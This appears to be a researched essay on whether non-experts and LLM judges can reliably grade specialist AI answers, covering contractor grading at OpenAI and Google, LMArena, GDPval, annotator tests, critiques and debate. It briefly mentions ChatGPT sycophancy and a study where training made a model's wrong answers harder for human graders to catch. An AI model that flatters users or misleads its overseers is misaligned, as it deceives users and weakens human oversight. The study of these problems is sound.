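Simple tasks seem to give more consistent results when a study is repeated. In another repeated study, 20 graders sorted texts into two categories and rated their clarity and fluency from 1 to 7. Belz and colleagues compared the scores from the two studies using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was 6% for sorting and between 12% and 18% for the ratings.

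A later ReproHum study, *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), looked for the causes by repeating an evaluation of fluency with a broader range of graders, with the same graders at a different time, and with a different definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been quite ambiguous. More graders would help with the shortage of ratings, but fixing an ambiguous task requires a better question.

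*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), another ReproHum paper, points out that researchers check automatic measures of text quality against human scores, so when the reliability of the human scores is unknown, the reliability of the automatic measures is too. This problem matters more as researchers hand grading over to models. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on generated text. The share with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their LLM judge against people.

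### OpenAI's contractors

Companies publish less about their grading than researchers do, so some of the most detailed accounts come from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, used internal documents to describe how hundreds of contractors grade ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. The work has three stages:

1. The contractor reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation.
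2. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT has generated.

According to one of the guides for contractors, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user wants, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". That is a high-level guideline, but contractors also have other instructions. The documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human, which are narrower targets than "helpful".

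The second stage is a sensible check, because a contractor who has misunderstood the request will probably reveal it in the summary. It is less useful for finding gaps in knowledge, because anyone can summarise the warfarin question as "she missed a tablet and wants to know what to do" without knowing the answer. The written critique in the third stage may reveal more. If a contractor praises the advice to take two tablets, a reviewer who knows the subject can see that the contractor missed the error, which a score of 5 alone wouldn't show.

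Contractors sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT before, which can help them judge whether an answer suits that person. However, OpenAI also runs the conversations through software that removes personal information, and it can remove too much. A good answer about warfarin may depend on the patient's other medicines, so even a cardiologist could misjudge the answer if those were missing.

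### Contractors who don't do the grading themselves

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on other OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. Contractors are not allowed to use AI in this work, but some do. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said companies had dismissed people for it. One of the three admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

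Other contractors check the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain kinds of punctuation and very fast completion. They are told that AI-detection tools are unreliable and not to use them. Most of these signs appear only in written feedback, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better but writes the critique themselves would be much harder to catch.

This kind of cheating can make the ratings look better, because contractors who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree. But they will also share the chatbot's mistakes, so their ratings provide much less independent evidence than ratings from the same number of people working separately.

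A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is, but we can estimate how much harm it would do. Suppose careful contractors pick the better of two responses 80% of the time. If 5% of the workforce chooses at random, the better response gets 78.5% of the votes. If that 5% always picks the worse response, the better one still gets 76%. Ignorance that contractors share does more harm, because it can make the wrong answer win.

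Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", forbids them to use language models for the work and removes those who do. So a contractor isn't necessarily a non-expert, but expertise helps only when it matches the prompt. ChatGPT's users ask about many subjects, and an experienced lawyer who is given the warfarin question is a non-expert on that task.

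### Google's rule on specialist prompts

Graders can also decline questions they don't understand. Until December 2024, contractors who graded answers from Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which followed up a report by TechCrunch, the new guidelines required them not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge.

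Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists two remaining reasons for skipping a task: something essential was missing, such as the full prompt or response, or the content was harmful and required a special consent form. It also reports that one contractor objected, having thought skipping was meant to pass the task to someone who knew more.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

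The first part of the reply is reasonable, because someone who knows nothing about the heart can still see that an answer about heart disease is badly organised. Whether the new rule works depends on the form. If it has separate scores for clarity and accuracy, and contractors can leave accuracy blank, Google gets useful information and loses nothing. If it has only one overall score, the warfarin answer gets a 5 both from a contractor who ignores accuracy as instructed and from one who guesses accuracy from the fluent writing. The note helps only if someone acts on it, by discarding those scores or sending the answers to a cardiologist.

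The second part of the reply is less reassuring, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most contractors make. A company that relied on these averages could believe its medical answers were improving when only their style was improving. Ratings that don't directly affect a model can still influence it if managers use them to decide which version to release.

The old rule also had weaknesses. It relied on contractors to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and a contractor who wrongly believed that a double dose makes up for a missed one would have seen no reason to skip a question about missed doses. If nobody with the right training graded the skipped tasks, the average grade would have covered only answers to everyday questions.

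GlobalLogic later laid off more than 200 contractors who had worked on Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, which summarizes reporting by Wired. Internal documents described in the article suggest that the company was using the contractors' ratings to automate their job. If so, an automated grader could learn to miss the same errors the contractors missed, and continue to miss them after the contractors left.

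### From ratings to a model

We can't tell from any of these accounts how much a bad rating changes ChatGPT or Gemini, because a company may discard ratings from contractors who fail hidden tests, give more weight to specialists, or use one group's ratings for tone and another's for facts. Leaked guides don't include the scores, and contractors don't see the training that follows. Audits of published papers are even less help here, since most of the evaluations they cover compare finished systems.

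To measure the effect, a developer could collect ratings of the same specialist answers from non-experts and experts, train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one on each set of ratings, and have other experts count the errors in each copy's new answers. Wen and colleagues came closest to running this experiment, but they didn't compare expert and non-expert ratings.

### Votes from the public

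Companies also cite scores from LMArena, a public website where anyone can compare models for free. It began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers from several universities, and had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor then votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards learns the models' names.

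The site turns the votes into ratings using methods such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts that

chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

A model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of votes. Doubling every strength would leave the predictions unchanged, so the ratings are only relative. If every model became equally more likely to recommend a double dose of warfarin, the ratings wouldn't change. They can show which model visitors prefer, but not whether any model is good enough to answer medical questions.

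LMArena's voters have one advantage over contractors because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. A programmer can paste in a problem from work and see which answer solves it. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a patient who asks what to do about a missed tablet can't judge which response is accurate.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site's method, tested visitors' votes by having two experts judge some of the same comparisons. Across two sets of comparisons, visitors and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other on 79.4% of one set and 89.8% of the other. The paper attributes most of the experts' disagreements with each other to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the additional disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

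The gap was larger in one set than in the other. In the set where the experts agreed 79.4% of the time, visitors agreed with one expert 73.8% of the time and with the other 83.1%, an average about a point below the experts' figure. In the other set, the experts agreed with each other at least 6 points more often than they agreed with the visitors.

None of these percentages is corrected for chance. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two models in every comparison, and its opponents were much weaker. If visitors and experts each preferred GPT-4 Turbo 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would still agree 68% of the time.

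Studies sometimes use the word "expert" broadly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which studied the Chatbot Arena site and a set of 80 questions, used 58 "expert-level" graders. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowdworkers.

### Professional graders

OpenAI used a stricter definition for GDPval, a test of how well models do professional work such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, people in the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

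Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed 1,980 comparisons, nine per task. A contractor who rates chatbot answers in a few minutes does a very different job, so some of the benefit of professional grading may come from the extra time.

Any two professionals agreed 71% of the time. This is lower than the agreement between LMArena's visitors and the experts in most of the comparisons above, but it doesn't mean the professionals were worse graders. People agree more easily when one answer is clearly better, and the best models in GDPval came close to matching the human work. The tasks were also longer and more complicated than a typical chatbot question.

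We can roughly estimate each professional's accuracy by assuming that every comparison has a right answer and that professionals judge independently. By the earlier formula for two equally accurate graders, 71% agreement then means that each is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. Both assumptions are generous, because some comparisons have no right answer and people in the same occupation may share tastes.

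The professionals considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, so their overall preference has the same weighting problem as any other single score. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, and graders judged its work at least as good as the human version 47.6% of the time. It was particularly strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Someone who needs correct calculations more than attractive slides might therefore prefer GPT-5 despite its lower overall score. OpenAI could separate these strengths because the graders also had to explain their choices.

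The grading wasn't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An experienced grader could have recognised some of the models and let their reputations influence the grades.

Because expert comparisons are expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate them. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute. Another way to save experts' time is to have them write criteria for others to apply, as the physicians did for HealthBench. This works best when experts can list the important facts in advance, which is easier for a question about a missed dose of warfarin than for a week's work on a legal case.

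## Models as graders and as assistants to graders

An LLM judge might catch the double dose in the warfarin answer, because current models can answer many medical questions that most crowdworkers can't. But developers train models on human-written text and often on human ratings, so a judge may share lay graders' preference for fluent, confident answers.

### Agreement with people across tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 models grade JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already graded. They gave the models the human graders' original instructions where these were available.

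GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, had an average kappa of 0.28 with people when sorting items into categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 when using a scale. The results varied widely between tasks:

| What the graders judged | GPT-4o with the human graders | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction (kappa) | 0.84 | not reported |
| The same, with pairs designed to mislead (kappa) | 0.58 | not reported |
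| Whether a summary is true to its source (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations from 2020 (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Medical safety (kappa) | 0.01 | not reported |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o predicted the group's view of a recipe better than a typical member of the group did, but it did badly on safety. Models often gave an explanation instead of a medical verdict, and the researchers replaced such replies with random labels, which pulls kappa towards 0. The random labels may explain some of the medical result, but they can't produce a clearly negative kappa.

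When grading on scales, all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly graded different datasets, and the experts' tasks may have been harder, so the comparison is rough. In one set of conversations that both groups graded for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was about the same with experts (−0.20) as with crowdworkers (−0.22).

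### Model judges and specialists

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests in dietetics and 25 in mental health. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two AI answers to requests in their field, and an LLM judge did the same. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

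Whether 64% agreement is poor depends on how often two psychologists agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with professionals at a similar rate, which was close to how often the professionals agreed with each other.

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of agreement in a more recent study, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected questions from community health workers in Rwanda and answers from models and clinicians. Six other clinicians and five LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. An LLM judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

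| Grader | Criteria matched | Usual difference from the clinicians | Increase in the odds of a higher score for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 | Mixed | 157% |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsher | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | More lenient | 238% |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed | 98% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 20% |

(The last column is for answers one standard deviation longer.)

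Some of these failures are easy to fix. If GPT-5 scores every answer half a point too low, it fails the test but still ranks the answers correctly, and a developer can add the half point back. The failure on demographic bias is a worse problem. The clinicians saw some potential for bias in the answers, but virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, so no adjustment to those judges' scores can show which answers are more biased.

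The model judges also agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, but they agreed less with the clinicians than the clinicians agreed among themselves. Average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. When the same model graded the answers twice, kappa between its two sets of grades was 0.90. Combining several judges into a weighted "jury" raised the number of matched criteria only from four to five, as we would expect if the judges share many of their errors.

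For their part, the clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating when a human had written the answer. The human-written answers may have been better, or the clinicians may have recognised a familiar style.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for each case, such as which medicine and dose the answer should mention. The Rwandan judges had general criteria, such as alignment with medical consensus, and no local clinical guidelines. Specific criteria may therefore help models for the same reason they help laypeople.

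Newer model judges still agree only weakly with experts on general criteria. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared ratings by GPT-5.2 and a Claude model with clinicians' ratings of AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. The average rank correlation with the clinicians was about 0.2 for both models. For one of the tools, showing GPT-5.2 an answer written by a clinician raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.22.

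Models do much better when the answer is in the text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as finding where a diagnosis appeared in a list. It found at least 96% of what an experienced clinician found, and at least 95% of what it reported matched the clinician's answers. A careful layperson might also do well on such tasks.

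### Models and non-experts on the same task

To find out whether a model is a better choice than non-experts, researchers need to have both grade the same answers and compare their grades with experts' grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded answers about laboratory techniques. GPT-4.1 graded the same work using the same rubrics.

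| Average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale | Non-experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| Biology answers | 18.7% | 13.4% |

GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts than the non-experts did on both tasks, but the biology result is uncertain. Adjusting for differences between individual graders reduced the biology gap to 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The baseline error in that analysis was 13.7%, so the analysis seems to compare GPT-4.1 with one of the better non-experts. With only three people, we can't tell whether that person or the others were more typical. On essays, the adjusted gap was 3 points and statistically significant.

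The non-expert biology graders had an expert-written list of 1 to 22 things to look for on each question, yet their scores were off by almost a fifth of the scale. The answers came from Mistral-7B, a weak model by current standards, so their faults may have been easier to see than a current model's.

Dividing the biology task into one yes-or-no question per item helped the weaker models. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16% but didn't help GPT-4.1, which could already handle the full list at once.

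Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as their non-experts, and would cost less than a four-hundredth as much if the non-experts were paid typical crowdworker rates. A developer might reasonably choose the model even if it were only as accurate as the non-experts. But average error doesn't show which mistakes a grader makes, and a model whose grades are closer to the experts' on most answers could still miss the dangerous ones.

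### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether a model may replace a human grader. It usually needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

1. The people and the model grade the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining people.
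3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
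5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the model ties with the first person on 65, does better on 20 and does worse on 15. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.85 and the person's is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.1, the model needs a share above 0.70, which it exceeds by 0.15. The standard error of the difference between the shares is about 0.06, so the model wins this comparison comfortably.

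The test measures how well the model fits in with a particular group. Consider again a set of 100 medical answers, ten of them dangerous. One model accepts every answer, and another rejects exactly the ten dangerous ones. The table shows which would pass:

| Reference group | Model that accepts everything | Model that rejects the dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three non-experts who accept everything | Passes | Fails |
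| Three cardiologists who reject the ten | Passes | Passes |
| The same cardiologists, with rare labels given more weight | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, the careless model ties with the non-experts on every item. The accurate model is counted as losing on the ten answers it correctly rejected, which is enough for it to fail with an allowance of 0.1.

In the second row, the careless model passes even against an expert panel, because it loses on only 10% of the items and the allowance for experts is 20 points. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels. When the sound and dangerous answers get equal total weight, the careless model's share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and it fails. But weighting wouldn't change the result in the first row, because non-experts who accept everything never use the rare label.

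The problem also occurs in real data. Three experts rated summaries for consistency with their sources and gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores, and it passed the test for consistency. But across all the qualities in that dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except the one of experts' comparisons of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o passed overall against experts' ratings of emotional support, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities in that dataset.

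A variant of the test compares a model with non-experts when a researcher has only one trusted expert. The model and several non-experts grade items that the expert has graded, and the researcher checks whose grades are closer to the expert's. The model can then get credit for noticing an error that the non-experts miss. The result still depends on who the non-experts are, since recruiting careless people could make a mediocre model look good. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe their annotators and publish the annotations.

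### Replacement tests with current models

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test for crowdsourced data, where different people grade different items. The test repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%.

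They tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each model and dataset raised this to 47%. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on judgments of persuasiveness.

One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But the people were right 94% of the time, because almost anyone can recognise the objects in a photograph. The result is therefore good evidence that the test works when the graders are competent, but little evidence that it works when they can't see the errors. Omar and colleagues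 acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model and the people share.

The choice of annotators also matters when no answer is clearly right. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the reference was the whole group of annotators. When the researchers instead used each of 13 demographic groups as the reference, only one model passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx annotators.

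### Critiques for human graders

A model can also point out possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. For example, a critique might tell a lay grader that taking two warfarin tablets after a missed dose raises the risk of bleeding. A grader who didn't already know this could look it up in the drug's leaflet. A contractor who secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better gets a verdict instead, with much less to check.

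Early experiments suggest that model-written critiques help people find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for flaws in summaries of a text. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques could be useful even if some were wrong, because people could check them against the text.

Critiques can also point out errors that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code, and it sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. But these people were experienced with code, and a lay grader may be unable to tell which reports are false.

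For example, suppose a critic objects to eight of the ten dangerous medical answers and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A grader who believes every objection rejects 26 answers, most of them sound. If the grader can look up the facts and dismiss two thirds of the false objections, they reject only six sound answers. A grader who can't check the objections adds nothing to the critic's verdicts. Without feedback, such a grader may also keep trusting a bad critic, as participants in the earlier persuasion experiments kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

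### Two models arguing opposite sides

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. Each model has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes, so it should object when the other makes a misleading argument.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Judges who saw a debate between LLM debaters, who could read the stories and quote from them, chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question and the possible answers.

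Some of that gain comes simply from seeing information about the story. A fairer comparison is with a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking with one adviser.

The format matters too. In an earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who read one argument for each side, with no rebuttals, did no better than people who read no arguments.

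All three debate studies used stories, where a layperson can settle many disputes by checking a quotation. Medical disputes are often harder to settle this way. If one model says to take two tablets and the other quotes the leaflet saying to take one, a layperson can probably choose correctly. But if both cite real studies and disagree about which applies to this patient, the layperson may go back to choosing the more confident writer. And if both models believe that a double dose is safe, neither will object to it.

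## When a non-expert assessment of specialist output can be relied on

Non-experts' grades of specialist answers are most trustworthy when any reader can observe the quality being graded, or when the graders have a correct answer to compare with. The grades are safer to use for claims about a model's average than for claims about single answers, and they are safe for comparing two models only if graders are equally likely to notice either model's faults.

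### Qualities that readers can observe

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) sensibly divided the grading between laypeople and clinicians. The researchers collected answers to 140 health questions from clinicians and from two models, Google's Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, a medical version of it that the paper introduced. One of five laypeople in India judged how helpful each answer was and whether it addressed what the person wanted to know. One of nine other clinicians judged its content without knowing who had written it.

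| Share of answers that... | Graders | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were helpful | Laypeople | 61% | 80% | 91% |
| addressed the question's intent | Laypeople | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| agreed with scientific consensus | Clinicians | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| left out important information | Clinicians | 47% | 15% | 11% |
| could lead to harm | Clinicians | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | Clinicians | 16% | 19% | 1% |

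The lay ratings of helpfulness put the three sources in a sensible order. They seem to correlate most closely with how much information is missing, perhaps because readers notice when an answer leaves out what to do next.

Lay ratings are not a reliable measure of whether answers contain incorrect content. Between Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, the share of answers that laypeople found unhelpful halved from 39% to 20%, while the share with incorrect or inappropriate content went from 16% to 19%, a rise that could be due to chance. A developer with only the lay ratings would have been right that Med-PaLM was more helpful, but wouldn't have known that nearly one in five of its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content. Laypeople also rated Med-PaLM within two percentage points of clinicians on addressing the intent of the question, although its answers contained such content about 13 times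 as often.

Even on suitable questions, lay ratings from different panels may not be comparable. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) used a later lay panel to grade answers to 140 questions by Med-PaLM and its successor, Med-PaLM 2. This panel judged that Med-PaLM addressed the question's intent 74% of the time, down from 94% with the first panel, and that Med-PaLM 2 did so 89% of the time. Comparing Med-PaLM 2's 89% with Med-PaLM's original 94% would suggest that the new model was worse, although the panel that graded both rated it 15 points higher.

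### Averages over many answers

Graders who disagree about individual texts can still agree about which systems are better. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) evaluates systems that turn data, such as weather records or phone specifications, into text. Three researchers from the project marked the errors in 240 texts, 60 from each of four systems. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

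| Type of error | Which words are wrong | Errors per text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Claim that the data can't confirm | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading statement | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

These graders were specialists with access to the source data, because the team considered the task too complex for crowdworkers. The study therefore shows how averaging affects disagreement, but not how well laypeople would have graded.

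The graders agreed closely on the systems partly because of averaging and partly because the systems differed enough to make ranking them easy. Across the five kinds of data, the graders found an average of 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text for the two best systems, and 1.98 and 2.56 for the other two. The alpha of 0.90 probably reflects this gap, and is weak evidence that graders could agree on which of the top two was better.

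Averaging didn't help with misleading statements. The graders may have consistently disagreed about what counts as misleading, or there may have been too few examples. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, found only 35 misleading statements in the same texts, compared with 284 incorrect facts.

High agreement on averages can also hide a shared bias, such as laypeople scoring medical answers by fluency. Suppose fluency earns one model's answers half a point more than another's on average, and each grade also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If two laypeople each compare one answer from each model, they prefer the same model only 54% of the time. If they compare averages of 60 answers per model, they prefer the same one 99% of the time.

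The laypeople would agree with one another just as well if the more fluent model recommended more double doses, so their agreement doesn't show that their grades are right. Crowdworkers' ratings of Chinese–English translations show that this is a real danger, because ranking the systems by their average ratings over a whole test set was little better than guessing.

### A reference answer to check against

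A reference answer lets graders check content that they couldn't judge alone. *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation* (2021) reports that annotators judging the answers of question-answering systems reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 when they had a human-written reference answer, compared with 0.14 when they didn't. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but we would expect such a difference if the annotators without a reference were partly guessing.

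Reference answers work particularly well for grading short factual answers. For *PEDANTS* (2024), crowdworkers used written rules with examples to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. The researchers gave them only answers whose wording differed from the reference, so they couldn't grade just by matching words. Two workers judged each of 6,626 answers and disagreed on 12%, with an alpha of 0.75. The non-lawyers who graded answers about statutes with the official answers in front of them agreed similarly well.

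Longer answers are harder to compare with a reference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers with half an hour of training scored answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer worth a 5. Two graders gave an answer the same score only 52% of the time and differed by more than two points 17% of the time.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found low agreement between annotators on conversations too. Annotators compared a model's next line with one by a professional writer, judging its content, its style and whether it was reasonable. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed in about a quarter of cases. A good reply needn't resemble the writer's, so the comparison often can't show whether the model's line is good.

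A layperson can judge whether the warfarin answer gets the most important point right if the reference says not to take a double dose and the task asks about that point separately. But graders may reject a correct answer because it differs from the reference, and if the reference is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

### Correcting for missed faults and false alarms

Researchers who know how often graders miss faults and flag sound answers can correct the total. The share of answers that graders flag is

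flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

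Suppose lay graders flag 30% of a model's answers, with the 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity that Chi and colleagues measured for endorsement. The true rate is then (0.30 + 0.86 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.86 − 1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.46, or about 35%.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. Even if the other two numbers are exactly right, the estimated true rate is 57% if sensitivity is 42%, the low end of its confidence interval, and 26% if it is 75%, the high end. Dividing by 0.46 also more than doubles any error in the flagged rate. If graders flagged only 10% of the answers, the formula would give a true rate of −9%, which is impossible.

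The correction can make a comparison between models worse if one model's faults are harder to see. In this example, 20% of each model's answers have faults, but graders catch 60% of Model A's faults and 40% of Model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged rate | 23% | 19% |
| Corrected rate, assuming 60% sensitivity for both | 20% | 11% |
| Corrected rate, using each model's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% |

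Model B looks better in the raw grades because its errors are harder to spot. Applying the same correction to both models widens the false gap from 4 to 9 percentage points.

Differences this large can occur with human graders. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers caught 59% of wrong answers before the model's training and 35% afterwards. The drop was widespread, as 71% of the readers made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, and so did 90% of the graders in the programming experiment.

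*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem with LLM judges. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. But when Mistral Large graded their answers, its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 about 13 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction widened that gap to 33 points. Neither estimate's confidence interval included the true difference.

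The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in Qwen 2.5's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader who flags at random and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

To check whether faults are equally visible, researchers need expert grades for each model. Measuring a sensitivity near 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 faulty answers. If 20% of answers are faulty, experts would have to grade about 460 answers per model to find that many. With those grades, researchers can estimate each model's fault rate directly and use the non-expert grades only to make the estimates more precise.

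### Grading in two stages

A two-stage design does this with a smaller expert sample:

1. Every model answers the same questions.
2. Non-experts grade all the answers.
3. The researchers draw a random sample of each model's answers.
4. Experts grade the sample without seeing the non-experts' grades or the models' names.
5. For each model, the researchers subtract the non-experts' flagged rate in the sample from the experts' fault rate in the same sample.
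6. They add the difference to the non-experts' flagged rate on the remaining answers.

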